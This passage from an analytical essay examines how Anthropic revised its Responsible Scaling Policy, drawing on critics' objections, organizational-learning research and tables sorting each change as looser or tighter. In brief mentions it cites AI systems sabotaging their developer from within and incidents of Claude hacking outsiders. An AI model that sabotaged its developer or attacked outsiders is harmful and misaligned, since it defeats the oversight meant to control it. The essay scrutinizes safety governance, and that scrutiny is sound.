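| Whom the standard leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Having persistent access to systems that process model weights, or being able to request temporary access |
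| When protection will improve | During preparations for ASL-4 | During preparations for higher security levels |

Version 2.2 defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, though the word normally describes skill. An employee of ordinary ability who could request temporary access to the relevant systems now counted as sophisticated, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop that person from stealing the weights. It still required protection against theft by employees who neither had such access nor could request it.

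Eight days later, on May 22, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced that the company was applying the ASL-3 standard for the first time. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2.

Anthropic calls the change to the footnote "a minor revision" on its policy page. In the changelog, it defends the change separately for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For biological weapons, it argues that jailbreaks matter more than theft and that the few employees able to steal a model do not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, it says the danger generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

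The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected publicly the day after the activation. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees it covered or what counted as a system that processes weights. He thought the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff if the phrase included any direct work with the weights. In a later argument over the same wording, one critic said he had understood it to mean 50 to 100 people, and estimated that someone else's proposed definition would include 2,000 to 3,000.

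The standard still required Anthropic to protect itself against organized crime, and Greenblatt also doubted that it could do so without meeting the original bar for employees. Criminals commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Anthropic had said in 2024 that a compromised employee device was its greatest exposure.

His other main objection was that ASL-3 has to protect every model up to the next level, including ones just short of substantially helping a state weapons program or dramatically speeding up AI progress. People would want to steal such a model for many reasons, and a less careful developer might get it. Somewhat oddly, the policy still required ASL-3 security at the AI R&D-4 threshold, even though, according to the changelog, theft had little to do with the danger there.

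The timing also raised the possibility that Anthropic had briefly broken its own rule. The policy required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would change the standard if the security it had ready met the old one. He could think of innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were good enough but too burdensome to keep, and the policy did allow interim measures such as storing the weights on an isolated network. Or it might have reached its decision about the model only after May 14, although that would have left just eight days before release. Outsiders could not tell which of these had happened.

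Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about biology and did not think the lower security created much immediate danger. He also gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes and the reasons for them. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to need ASL-3 protection as Anthropic's new model, and that both had much weaker safeguards.

Karnofsky's later view that stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available makes the company's explanation harder to accept in full. In the changelog, the company had said that the danger did not call for it. Both reasons may be true, but only Karnofsky's explains why the change came eight days before the standard took effect, and the changelog does not mention it. The most favorable reading is that staff disagreed about what the old footnote required and somebody had to settle the question before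 certifying compliance. That would make the timing innocent, but it would not explain why the company said the protection was unnecessary when the problem was feasibility.

Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's decision in March to drop its promise to define ASL-4 before any model reached ASL-3. The publication Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company's main version history did not flag the removal. The history lists a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever safeguards change, without saying what it replaced. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the published versions. The changelog attached to the policy does state plainly that Anthropic had dropped the promise, so the company disclosed the change but did not make it easy to notice.

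### What the promises earned

Anthropic's critics also argue that it had already benefited from its old commitments by the time it decided they had been misread. At least one senior employee had encouraged that reading. In 2023 somebody complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy and that the conditions were "very clear". He quoted its promise to stop scaling or delay release whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only been explaining what the text said, and had not claimed that it would never change.

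His distinction is correct but doesn't help much, since the original question was about what the company would do. Williams and Freund, who are friendlier to the rewrite, also note that the old policy presented some recommendations for the whole industry as unilateral commitments. The public therefore had good reason to read those recommendations as commitments.

Habryka says the promises gave people social permission to work at Anthropic and kept critics "off their back", while many of those employees became extremely rich. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 to worry less because the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it abandoned that idea, he says, the safety policy became the new reassurance. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but he says it should have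 known people believed this and were making career decisions because of it. He saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

The policy also brought influence. When it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said one of the old policy's successes was encouraging other developers to adopt somewhat similar standards. Habryka thinks the influence reached the whole AI safety movement, and guesses that about 60 percent of the movement's talent and funding went into plans built on capability tests and conditional commitments. Others in the field thought he was exaggerating.

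He also believes the promises misled people about security. He says people often told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When Habryka answered that China would just steal the model, they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. The May 2025 policy would have encouraged that belief, since it called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By then Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for three months. However, one person who had often discussed security against state attackers with funders and policy groups could not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy, so it is unclear how many decisions the promise affected.

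The benefits gave Anthropic a reason to promise too much, but they don't show that it meant to deceive anyone, because a sincere promise earns trust as well. This incentive to overpromise weakens Karnofsky's worry that harsh criticism of retreats will teach companies to promise less, since some of Anthropic's critics think it should have promised less.

### The political climate as an excuse

Anthropic partly blames a political climate hostile to regulation. One reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that developers help create that climate. The reader argued that Amodei could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, and that Anthropic should be "screaming from the rooftops" if incentives were forcing it to give up things that are good for human survival. Another reader quoted Karnofsky's concession that "we can't leave this up to the companies" and asked what he and Anthropic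 were doing about it. One reply was that version 3.0 is part of the answer, because it discloses the risks and sets out what the whole industry would have to do. A third reader found Anthropic's message more ambiguous and cited its comments on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024.

A different commenter questioned whether politics had been as unhelpful as Anthropic suggests. The European code of practice calls for developers to proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable, and state laws in California and New York require them to follow the frameworks they publish. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to rewrite its framework so that it could follow it without binding itself. A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to weaken those frameworks, whatever they have learned. The effect on Anthropic is probably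 indirect, since it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, though that document has also drawn criticism.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the rewrite in a list of nine complaints that, in his view, raised the question of what kind of company Anthropic is. Mowshowitz sets out the full list. Four complaints concerned the company's growth: its own chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on faster AI research. In two others, Calvin objected that version 3.0 had dropped the unilateral commitment to slow or stop, and that the Frontier Compliance Framework contained nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its models internally.

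The last three were political. Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and it later walked that letter back. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and it had circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei replied that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. He called the first four items ordinary business, admitted that the company could have handled the last three better, and defended both changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility. He argued that many of Calvin's complaints follow from the company's strategy, which it has always stated openly, of staying at the frontier and showing that a leading developer can act responsibly, so that others have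 to do the same.

He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a cost to its business. It had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. It had put strict filters on biology after trials gave worrying results and after it blocked what may have been attempts to build weapons. He also cited the delayed release of its Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly. He thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases, but he doesn't regard any of these actions as a scheme.

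Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money. It is weaker evidence that the company keeps promises when doing so hurts it, because most of the items are decisions its leaders made as each situation arose. The biology filters are the main exception, since the old policy required safeguards of that kind and Anthropic built them. Mowshowitz had similarly written in April that he had more hope of a developer taking a stand now than of it keeping a promise to take one later. He has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurts the company.

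### Bad faith or self-deception

The critics disagree about what happened inside Anthropic. Habryka comes closest to alleging bad faith. He doubts that anyone misled the senior employees who had vouched for the policy, because they helped write it and were almost certainly involved in changing it. He also says that Anthropic often treated people who wanted clarity about its commitments as adversaries, though he exempts Karnofsky, whom he found consistent throughout. Mowshowitz thinks an outsider can't reasonably treat the false impression as an accident, but he writes that none of this means Anthropic doesn't care about safety.

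Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, says he never had any faith in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and asks people to notice how often his cynicism proves right. A LessWrong reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit but first wanted to see where he had called the policy empty in advance.

Other critics think the people involved are sincere. Nine months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Greenblatt replied to a reader who had dismissed safety frameworks as public relations. He wrote that Anthropic's employees do not see the policy that way and that Amodei probably doesn't either. But he expected that if the company could not meet a vague standard, its leaders would do whatever they thought best. He thought they might find a way to do so within the rules, edit the rules in a defensible way, or loosen them openly and cite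 competitors with worse precautions.

Another participant in that discussion said of the company's leaders that "their integrity is no match for the forces that they are being tested with". This person thought isolation made the problem worse, because employees cannot discuss most of their work with outsiders who might disagree. Someone else expected more episodes like the footnote and predicted that people inside the company would see them as necessary updates, obvious only in hindsight.

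Self-deception is the more plausible of the two charges, because it doesn't require anyone to have lied and it fits Karnofsky's report that he felt enormous pressure to reach convenient conclusions. But it is hard to test, because an employee who had honestly learned that a rule was mistaken would describe the experience in much the same way. Greenblatt's answer was to rely less on insiders' accounts of themselves. He argued that the public should not trust policies like Anthropic's to keep it safe without at least more outside auditing and public assessment of the risks.

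## How evidence can separate learning from rationalization

To tell learning from rationalization, an outsider has to compare a company's retrospective with other evidence. Close reading isn't enough because both can produce the same text, and even if a stated reason is true, it may not be the one the company acted on.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly evidence favors rationalization over learning. It is the probability of the evidence if the developer was rationalizing, divided by its probability if the developer had learned. A ratio above 1 favors rationalization, and a ratio below 1 favors learning. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help distinguish the two, however well documented it is.

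The ratio determines how far a reader should move from wherever they started:

odds of rationalization after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If evidence is four times as likely under rationalization as under genuine learning, a reader who starts at even odds should end at 4 to 1 in favor of rationalization, or 80 percent. A reader who starts at 20 percent should end at even odds. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about how likely it is that the company is rationalizing.

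A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. If an executive gives the same reason in a blog post and an interview, that counts as one piece of evidence. The method also works better on a single change than on a whole document, because a revision can mix learning with rationalization.

A company's stated reason usually has a ratio close to 1, because the company chose its words knowing that outsiders would read them.

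### How organizations misread their own experience

A developer can learn sincerely and still learn the wrong thing. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) describe organizations as learning when they turn inferences about the past into routines, which include the rules, procedures and shared beliefs that guide behavior. These inferences are often bad. They use "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misjudged which actions caused which results. If a target is too high for any routine to reach, the organization keeps changing its routines without finding one that works, even though each change feels like learning.

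This kind of mistake is easy to make with safety frameworks because they exist to prevent rare disasters. A developer whose models have not caused a catastrophe can't easily tell whether its rules prevented one or were unnecessary. Bank mergers are also infrequent and hard to judge afterwards. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of US bank mergers, found that the more managers believed their earlier acquisitions had succeeded, the worse the next merger turned out. The effect grew as managers gained experience and was weaker where banks had systematically written down what they knew.

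Interests also shape what people honestly believe. Levitt and March report that leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces, while their internal opponents tend to do the reverse. Advocates of a failing policy are inclined to think the organization did not pursue it vigorously enough. New leaders judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. After two years under the same safety framework, one group could therefore conclude that the rules were unworkable and another that nobody had seriously tried to follow them. Levitt and March still conclude that organizations learn, and they note that bargaining and deliberate choice also produce mistakes.

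A further difficulty is that some lessons concern methods and others concern goals. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schon call a change in what an organization does "single-loop learning" if its values stay the same, and "double-loop learning" if its values change too. They compare the first to a thermostat opening a valve to hold the temperature steady, and the second to changing the thermostat's setting. A developer that replaces a faulty biology test has changed its methods. It has changed its goals if it stops promising to keep risk below a certain level and promises to report the risk instead.

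Moving the setting can be an honest response to experience. Argyris and Schon describe a chemical company whose new research division produces inventions that don't fit the existing business. The managers find that they want growth and predictability but can't have both. If they examine why they hold each aim and what they would give up for it, and then set new priorities, they have learned something. If the chief executive's faction simply wins, or the two sides compromise because neither can prevail, the argument ends but no one has learned anything. The company might adopt the same policy either way. The difference would appear in the record of the discussion, which outsiders seldom see.

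Political scientists make a similar distinction. May (1999), in *Fostering Policy Learning*, separates instrumental from social policy learning and calls the concept elusive. A later review, *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023), groups May's 1992 work with research on policy instruments, where the lessons concern technical matters and implementation. It contrasts this with learning new values or beliefs about how to make policy. Outsiders have a better chance of checking an instrumental lesson, because they can ask whether a particular tool worked. They may have no comparable test when a company says it learned that its goal was wrong.

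### Explanations in annual reports

Business researchers have spent decades on a closely related problem. When companies explain their results to shareholders, they tend to credit good ones to management and blame bad ones on outside events. Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, review two explanations for this. Executives may be protecting their self-esteem or the company's image (the motivational account), or they may be reasoning from limited information and settling on the causes that seem most plausible to them (the informational account). Asking which explanation is right is nearly the same as asking whether a retrospective reflects rationalization or learning.

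Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, tried to separate honest reasoning from self-presentation by analyzing the causal explanations in letters to shareholders. When a company does badly in a good year for the economy, there are few plausible outside causes. On the informational account, executives reason honestly, so they should blame outside events less than they would in a bad year. On the motivational account, they mainly want to look good, so they have less reason to hold back. The letters showed the usual self-serving pattern, but neither account fully explained it. Explanations of bad results fitted the informational account, while explanations of good results fitted the motivational account better.

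Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study with 208 Singapore letters from a bad year, 1985, and a good year, 1994. The same pattern appeared, but this time the data strongly supported the informational account. Tsang suggested that East Asian managers pay more attention to circumstances when they explain events, although Tessarolo and colleagues note that he did not test this.

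Clapham and Schwenk looked at heavily regulated companies. They reasoned that if these companies were spinning their results, they would do it less than others because a regulator would see through it. They found the familiar pattern anyway, which suggests honest bias, provided the companies expected the regulator to notice. Other studies supported the motivational account, and the dispute was unresolved when Tessarolo and colleagues wrote their review.

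A company may admit its failures to appear in control rather than out of candor. In a 1984 study, Salancik and Meindl examined the reasons chief executives gave for their firms' results in shareholder reports over 18 years. Managers of firms with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable firms. Salancik and Meindl argue that these managers lacked real control over their results and accepted blame to appear in charge. When the managers did cite outside events, they also announced changes of executives, which implied that they were dealing with the problem. The firms that used these strategies performed better afterwards.

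The magazine CFO describes research by Lee, Peterson and Tiedens with a similar result. Shares of companies that took the blame for bad news did 14 to 19 percent better than those of companies that blamed uncontrollable causes such as the weather. The researchers were not sure that accepting the blame caused the difference. Still, admitting a fault can be good for business, especially if the fault is in the past and the company announces the remedy in the same document, as is usual in retrospectives. An admission is stronger evidence of candor if the company could have avoided some harm to itself by keeping quiet. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's assessors arguably passes that test.

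More recent research has made progress by comparing explanations with facts from outside the text. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) used computerized text analysis on a large sample of US annual reports. They estimated how much each firm could be expected to blame outside conditions, given how closely its performance depended on the economy and its industry. They called the expected amount credible and anything beyond it strategic. Both grew as performance worsened, so struggling companies had more valid excuses but also made more unjustified ones. Where the strategic part was larger, executive pay depended less on performance, which suggests that the unjustified excuses may have worked.

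Three AI developers with a handful of revisions each are too few for the same statistics. But an outsider can compare what a developer wrote with evidence it did not write or could not easily arrange. Five tests do this, based on the direction of the changes, whether outsiders had foreseen the problems, whether the claims are specific enough to check, why rivals converged on similar changes, and how the developer behaved later.

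### Direction

A developer that follows the evidence should sometimes find that its rules were too weak and tighten them, even though this puts it at some disadvantage, while one that is rationalizing will mostly find reasons to loosen them.

Suppose a company changes its policy eight times, and at least seven of the changes loosen it. If each change has a chance *p* of loosening the policy, the chance of seven or more loosenings is 8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸. If a rationalizing company loosens its policy nine times in ten, its chance of producing this record is 81 percent. An honest company's chance depends on how strict its first draft was.

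| Assumption about the first draft | Chance that an honest company loosens seven or more times | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| About right, so each change is as likely to tighten as to loosen | 3.5% | 23 |
| Too strict, so honest correction loosens four times in five | 50% | 1.6 |
| Equally likely to be either of these | 27% | 3 |

Starting from even odds, a ratio of 23 makes rationalization 96 percent likely, while a ratio of 1.6 makes it only 62 percent likely. The company's record is identical in both cases. We can therefore infer little from the direction of the company's changes until someone has judged, on separate grounds, whether the first draft was too strict. The company's decision to loosen the rules can't be evidence that it was, because that decision is what the test is supposed to explain.

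The calculation also assumes that the eight changes are independent, but real revisions are often made together. If a single decision by senior leadership settled all eight, they count as one change, and the ratio is only 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, even if the first draft was about right.

Counting changes is also a problem, because a reader could split one large change into three small ones or give a new reporting deadline the same weight as the loss of a commitment to pause. A company could add trivial requirements to make its record look more balanced.

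### Foresight

If a problem came to light only when staff tried to follow the policy, outsiders would probably have missed it beforehand, or at least been unable to settle whether it was real. A company's claim to have discovered a problem is therefore more suspicious if critics had described it clearly before the company made its promise. The company may have known about the problem all along and acted only when the rule became burdensome.

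A company that was warned earlier may still have genuinely learned from what happened later. People often hear a warning, sincerely disbelieve it, and change their minds after a bad experience. The company may also have received dozens of conflicting warnings with no good way to tell which were right.

Hindsight makes this test particularly easy to misuse. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes an experiment in which students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students saw only the account and a list of four possible outcomes. Others also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, and in most cases that statement was false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been.

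In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more probable if Fischhoff had told them it was true. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. In one group, students who were not told the outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those told the British had won put it at 57 percent. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told the British had won thought it highly relevant that the officers had learned caution after sharp defeats, while those told the Gurkhas had won did not. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated how much they would have known without it.

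The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the study, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know.

A reader who already knows which parts of a safety framework failed is in the same position as the students who had read the final sentence. An old criticism that happens to match the failure will stand out and seem more obviously right than it did at the time. The best protection is to use what critics published before the failure and to count the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved right. The company's staff have the same difficulty remembering what they expected, so even a sincere retrospective can be wrong about what the company once believed.

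### Specificity

A developer that learned from an event can usually say what happened, what staff had expected, and which clause they changed as a result. A developer that is rationalizing has fewer such details and a reason to prefer general statements that nobody can contradict. Gong and colleagues cite research finding that managers avoid explanations investors could easily refute. If the same is true of AI developers, a claim that outsiders can check deserves more weight than one they can't, even before anyone checks it.

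An honest developer may still have to be vague, because details of a failed safeguard could help a thief or someone trying to build a weapon, and details of an incident may be a customer's confidential information. Vagueness counts most against a developer when disclosure would have been harmless.

Accurate details can also be irrelevant. The Smith School of Business' *Cutting Through the Spin* (2014) summarizes research by Michael Kimbrough and Isabel Yanyan Wang on how companies explain their earnings. Many companies blamed the attacks of September 11, 2001, for disappointing earnings even when the attacks had played no part. In the early 2000s the doughnut company Krispy Kreme blamed its falling market share on low-carb diets. "Just because you cite a cause," Kimbrough says, does not mean investors should believe it.

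A developer might prove that its tests were slow even though it dropped them to meet a launch date. A detail is much more useful if it connects the experience the developer cites to the change it made. An internal memo recommending the change before it became commercially attractive would be good evidence of learning.

### Convergence

Kimbrough and Wang examined earnings announcements by 94 companies and found that investors compare a company's excuses with how others in its industry are doing. A company that blames market conditions is more believable if every competitor is struggling.

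The comparison is less helpful for safety frameworks, because rivals share incentives as well as obstacles. Three developers would probably make similar changes whether they had run into the same obstacle or wanted the same freedom. The similarity alone therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it does little to distinguish learning from rationalization.

When several developers make similar changes to their safety frameworks, the details may be more informative than the similarity itself. Developers that discovered a problem separately should have different evidence for it, and they will probably have noticed it at different times and fixed it in somewhat different ways. If commercial pressure caused the changes, they should cluster around rules that had become expensive, and the companies may give quite different reasons for them. It would also help to find an organization that made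 the same change with no money at stake.

Copying can make one lesson look like three independent ones. Companies may imitate one another to appear legitimate, and they hire one another's staff and consult the same experts. Levitt and March warn that organizations tend to exaggerate how much experience supports a lesson when they combine experiences that are not independent. They add that part of what an organization learns from others may be "an echo of its own previous knowledge," as in a Hans Christian Andersen story they cite, in which a rumor about a hen grows as it spreads and returns unrecognized to its original henhouse.

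Companies might also converge in good faith if their first drafts copied the same mistake from one proposal and each company later corrected it. But if that mistake made every draft too strict, it would also explain why the changes mostly loosened the rules. A reader who multiplied the likelihood ratios for the direction of the changes and for their convergence would then be counting the shared mistake twice.

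### Later conduct

People who have really learned something act on it even when doing so is inconvenient. For Argyris and Schon, rewriting a document is not enough; an organization must change its theory-in-use, the strategies and values that govern what its members actually do. If a developer says it dropped a rule because the rule was crowding out better safety work, better safety work should follow. If it says precise thresholds are impossible to set, it should not later rely on one that gives a convenient answer.

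A rationalizing developer is more likely to apply its lesson where the lesson allows something it wants and to ignore it elsewhere. The most useful cases are therefore those where following the lesson would cost money or delay a product, since otherwise a developer that learned and one that is rationalizing will probably both follow it. It also helps to write down what a lesson implies before looking at what the company did, because almost any behavior can seem consistent with the lesson afterward.

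Later bad conduct doesn't prove that a developer was insincere about what it had learned. The developer may have believed the lesson and then given in to pressure, or circumstances may have changed. Good conduct can also mislead, since a company may behave well for a few months while people are watching or because a law requires it.

A company's conduct after one explanation also affects how readers should treat its next one. Gong and colleagues found that investors normally reacted more strongly to a company's earnings when the company explained them credibly, but that this effect was weaker if the company had a recent history of making excuses.

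## Whether the lessons cut both ways

A company chooses which changes to mention when it announces a revision, so the direction test has to compare the policy versions themselves. Anthropic's policy suits the test best because the company publishes every version with a log of changes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often and explained less, so their frameworks serve only as a rough check.

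### Counting the changes

Each altered requirement counts as one change. A change is tighter if the new text requires more of the company in the same situation and looser if it requires less, though a looser change can still be sensible. A change is unclear if the answer depends on the case or on how one reads the old wording. New vocabulary doesn't count as a change, and neither does a reminder that the company may do something it was always free to do.

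Limits on action govern whether the company may train or deploy a model and how well it must secure it. Rules on disclosure and review govern what the company must write down, publish or show to others. Testing rules could go in either group. They count as limits on action here because test results determine when the limits apply, but the tables mark them separately so readers can regroup them.

### The four shortfalls of October 2024

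When Anthropic released version 2.0, it also reviewed how well it had followed version 1.0. It found four areas where it had fallen short of "the full letter" of its requirements.

The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra time to get better performance from the models, which improved the tests. The company clarified how to measure the interval and extended it to six months.

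The second shortfall concerned tests of autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks alone. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks listed in Version 1.0 with tasks they thought better represented work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, they should have amended it first. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity, and Anthropic said it would try to clear up other ambiguities before they caused trouble.

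Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before answering, or letting it try many times and keeping the best attempt (best-of-N). Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

The fourth shortfall was a missing safety margin. Version 1.0 called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" between the models Anthropic had tested and the point of danger. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions because, Anthropic said, its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Under the new policy, Anthropic would make informal estimates instead, though it said it might need quantitative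 predictions later.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk and drew two lessons: it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance. The first lesson loosens the rules, while the second makes the remaining rules harder to overlook.

The remedies mostly favored flexibility. In two of the four cases, Anthropic relaxed the requirement it had missed, and in a third it settled the ambiguity in favor of what staff had already done. Only the elicitation gap led it to change its own practice. That gap also mattered most for safety, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The elicitation rules in version 2.1 set a minimum amount of fine-tuning, but they mention neither technique that staff had left out.

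The late tests are a weak reason for the change Anthropic made. A three-day overrun might justify an extra week, but Anthropic added three months. Its better argument was that quarterly deadlines had kept it from testing more thoroughly, and that would have been just as true if every round had finished on time.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

The shortfalls account for only a few of the changes in version 2.0. The table also includes the two smaller revisions of 2025.

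| Version | Change | Governs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Early signs of self-replication prompt more tests, not ASL-3 automatically | Action | Looser |
| | New threshold for automating AI research | Action | Tighter |
| | ASL-3 safeguards defined by results, not by a list of controls | Action | Unclear |
| | ASL-3 security leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically | Action | Looser |
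| | ASL-2 security leaves out two kinds of attack | Action | Looser |
| | Different safeguards for internal use and trusted users | Action | Looser |
| | Broader competitor clause | Action | Looser |
| | New interim measures for when safeguards are missing | Action | Unclear |
| | A reasoned case replaces prespecified tests | Action (testing) | Looser |
| | Six months between full tests, up from three | Action (testing) | Looser |
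| | Elicitation has to match likely attackers, not use 1 percent of compute | Action (testing) | Unclear |
| | Informal estimates replace the sixfold buffer | Action (testing) | Looser |
| | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Disclosure | Tighter |
| | Comments from internal teams and outside experts | Disclosure | Tighter |
| | Public page for report overviews and plans | Disclosure | Tighter |
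| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Action | Tighter |
| | AI research threshold split in two | Action | Unclear |
| | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Action (testing) | Looser |
| | Review of all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Disclosure | Tighter |
| 2.2 | ASL-3 security leaves out more insiders | Action | Looser |

Between versions 1.0 and 2.1, Anthropic reduced the protection its standard required against states, though in its log it describes the change as a clarification of which attackers the standard covered. In version 1.0, Anthropic said that advanced attackers such as states should be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". By version 2.1, the standard still required Anthropic to resist states that used broad, untargeted methods, but it no longer covered state programs that specifically target the company.

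The end of prespecified tests is harder to classify as a loosening or a tightening. When Anthropic posted *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on LessWrong in October 2024, one reader complained that everything now depended on the judgment of two executives. Another replied that version 1.0 had not fully specified any test either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case staff had already made that a model was safely below a threshold. The first reader apologized and conceded both points, but still thought the triggers had become weaker. That seems right, because version 1.0 tied at least one consequence to a score. However, the new policy does require more work from staff, who must now argue that a model is well short of the threshold.

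The change to the self-replication trigger shows how a lesson can loosen a rule and still be sound. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger mainly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. The LessWrong critic objected that the new trigger, the ability to do AI research, was far more dangerous than the old one.

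It is unclear whether the interim measures made the framework less strict. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic found that a released model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and later conduct or publish a detailed post-mortem. Version 2.0 let the company continue with temporary protections, and the second LessWrong reader noticed that it set no limit on how long. But the protections had to provide the same level of assurance as the full standard.

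### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The wording was more practical by March 2025. Version 2.1 explained what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately:

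1. The company would look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses or storing its weights on an isolated network.
2. If that failed, it would withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a weaker one. It would delete weights that it could not secure.
3. It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready.

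Anthropic also promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses and to run exercises for emergencies, including a pause in training.

These promises had limits. Anthropic called the need for the second step "unlikely". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether an interim measure was adequate, and they were to choose the adequate measure that disrupted customers least. Training could continue once the ASL-3 security measures were ready, even if the protections against misuse weren't. Still, the text specified a trigger, a response and a condition for resuming, so an outsider with the facts could have judged whether the company complied.

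Version 3.0 has no equivalent. Williams and Freund note that it also removed the policy's description as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay only in the two situations that depend on what its competitors do. Otherwise it must publish its risk assessment and explain why it believes the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do.

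In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4, it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That may be sincere, but it creates no requirement, so it doesn't count as a tightening.

### What version 3.0 added and removed

| Change in version 3.0 | Governs | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause, withdraw or delete gives way to delay in two competitor-dependent situations | Action | Looser |
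| Security against state-level thieves becomes an industry recommendation | Action | Looser |
| Lower AI research threshold and its required safety argument removed | Action | Looser |
| Radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers removed | Action | Looser |
| Emergency exercises no longer required | Action | Looser |
| ASL-3 protections stay whatever rivals do | Action | Tighter |
| Effort to match a rival's better safeguards at similar cost | Action | Tighter |
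| Risk Reports every three to six months | Disclosure | Tighter |
| Public safety goals, with results | Disclosure | Tighter |
| Outside review of some Risk Reports | Disclosure | Tighter |
| Reporting on opportunities for models to commit sabotage | Disclosure | Tighter |
| Regular staff see full reports, not summaries | Disclosure | Tighter |
| More ways to report violations, with quarterly updates to the board | Disclosure | Tighter |
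| Board and Trust approve decisions that rest largely on comparison with rivals | Disclosure | Unclear |
| Board sees reports after approval, not before each major deployment | Disclosure | Looser |

The first row combines several requirements because they all enforced the same promise. Splitting it would only add to the number of loosened limits.

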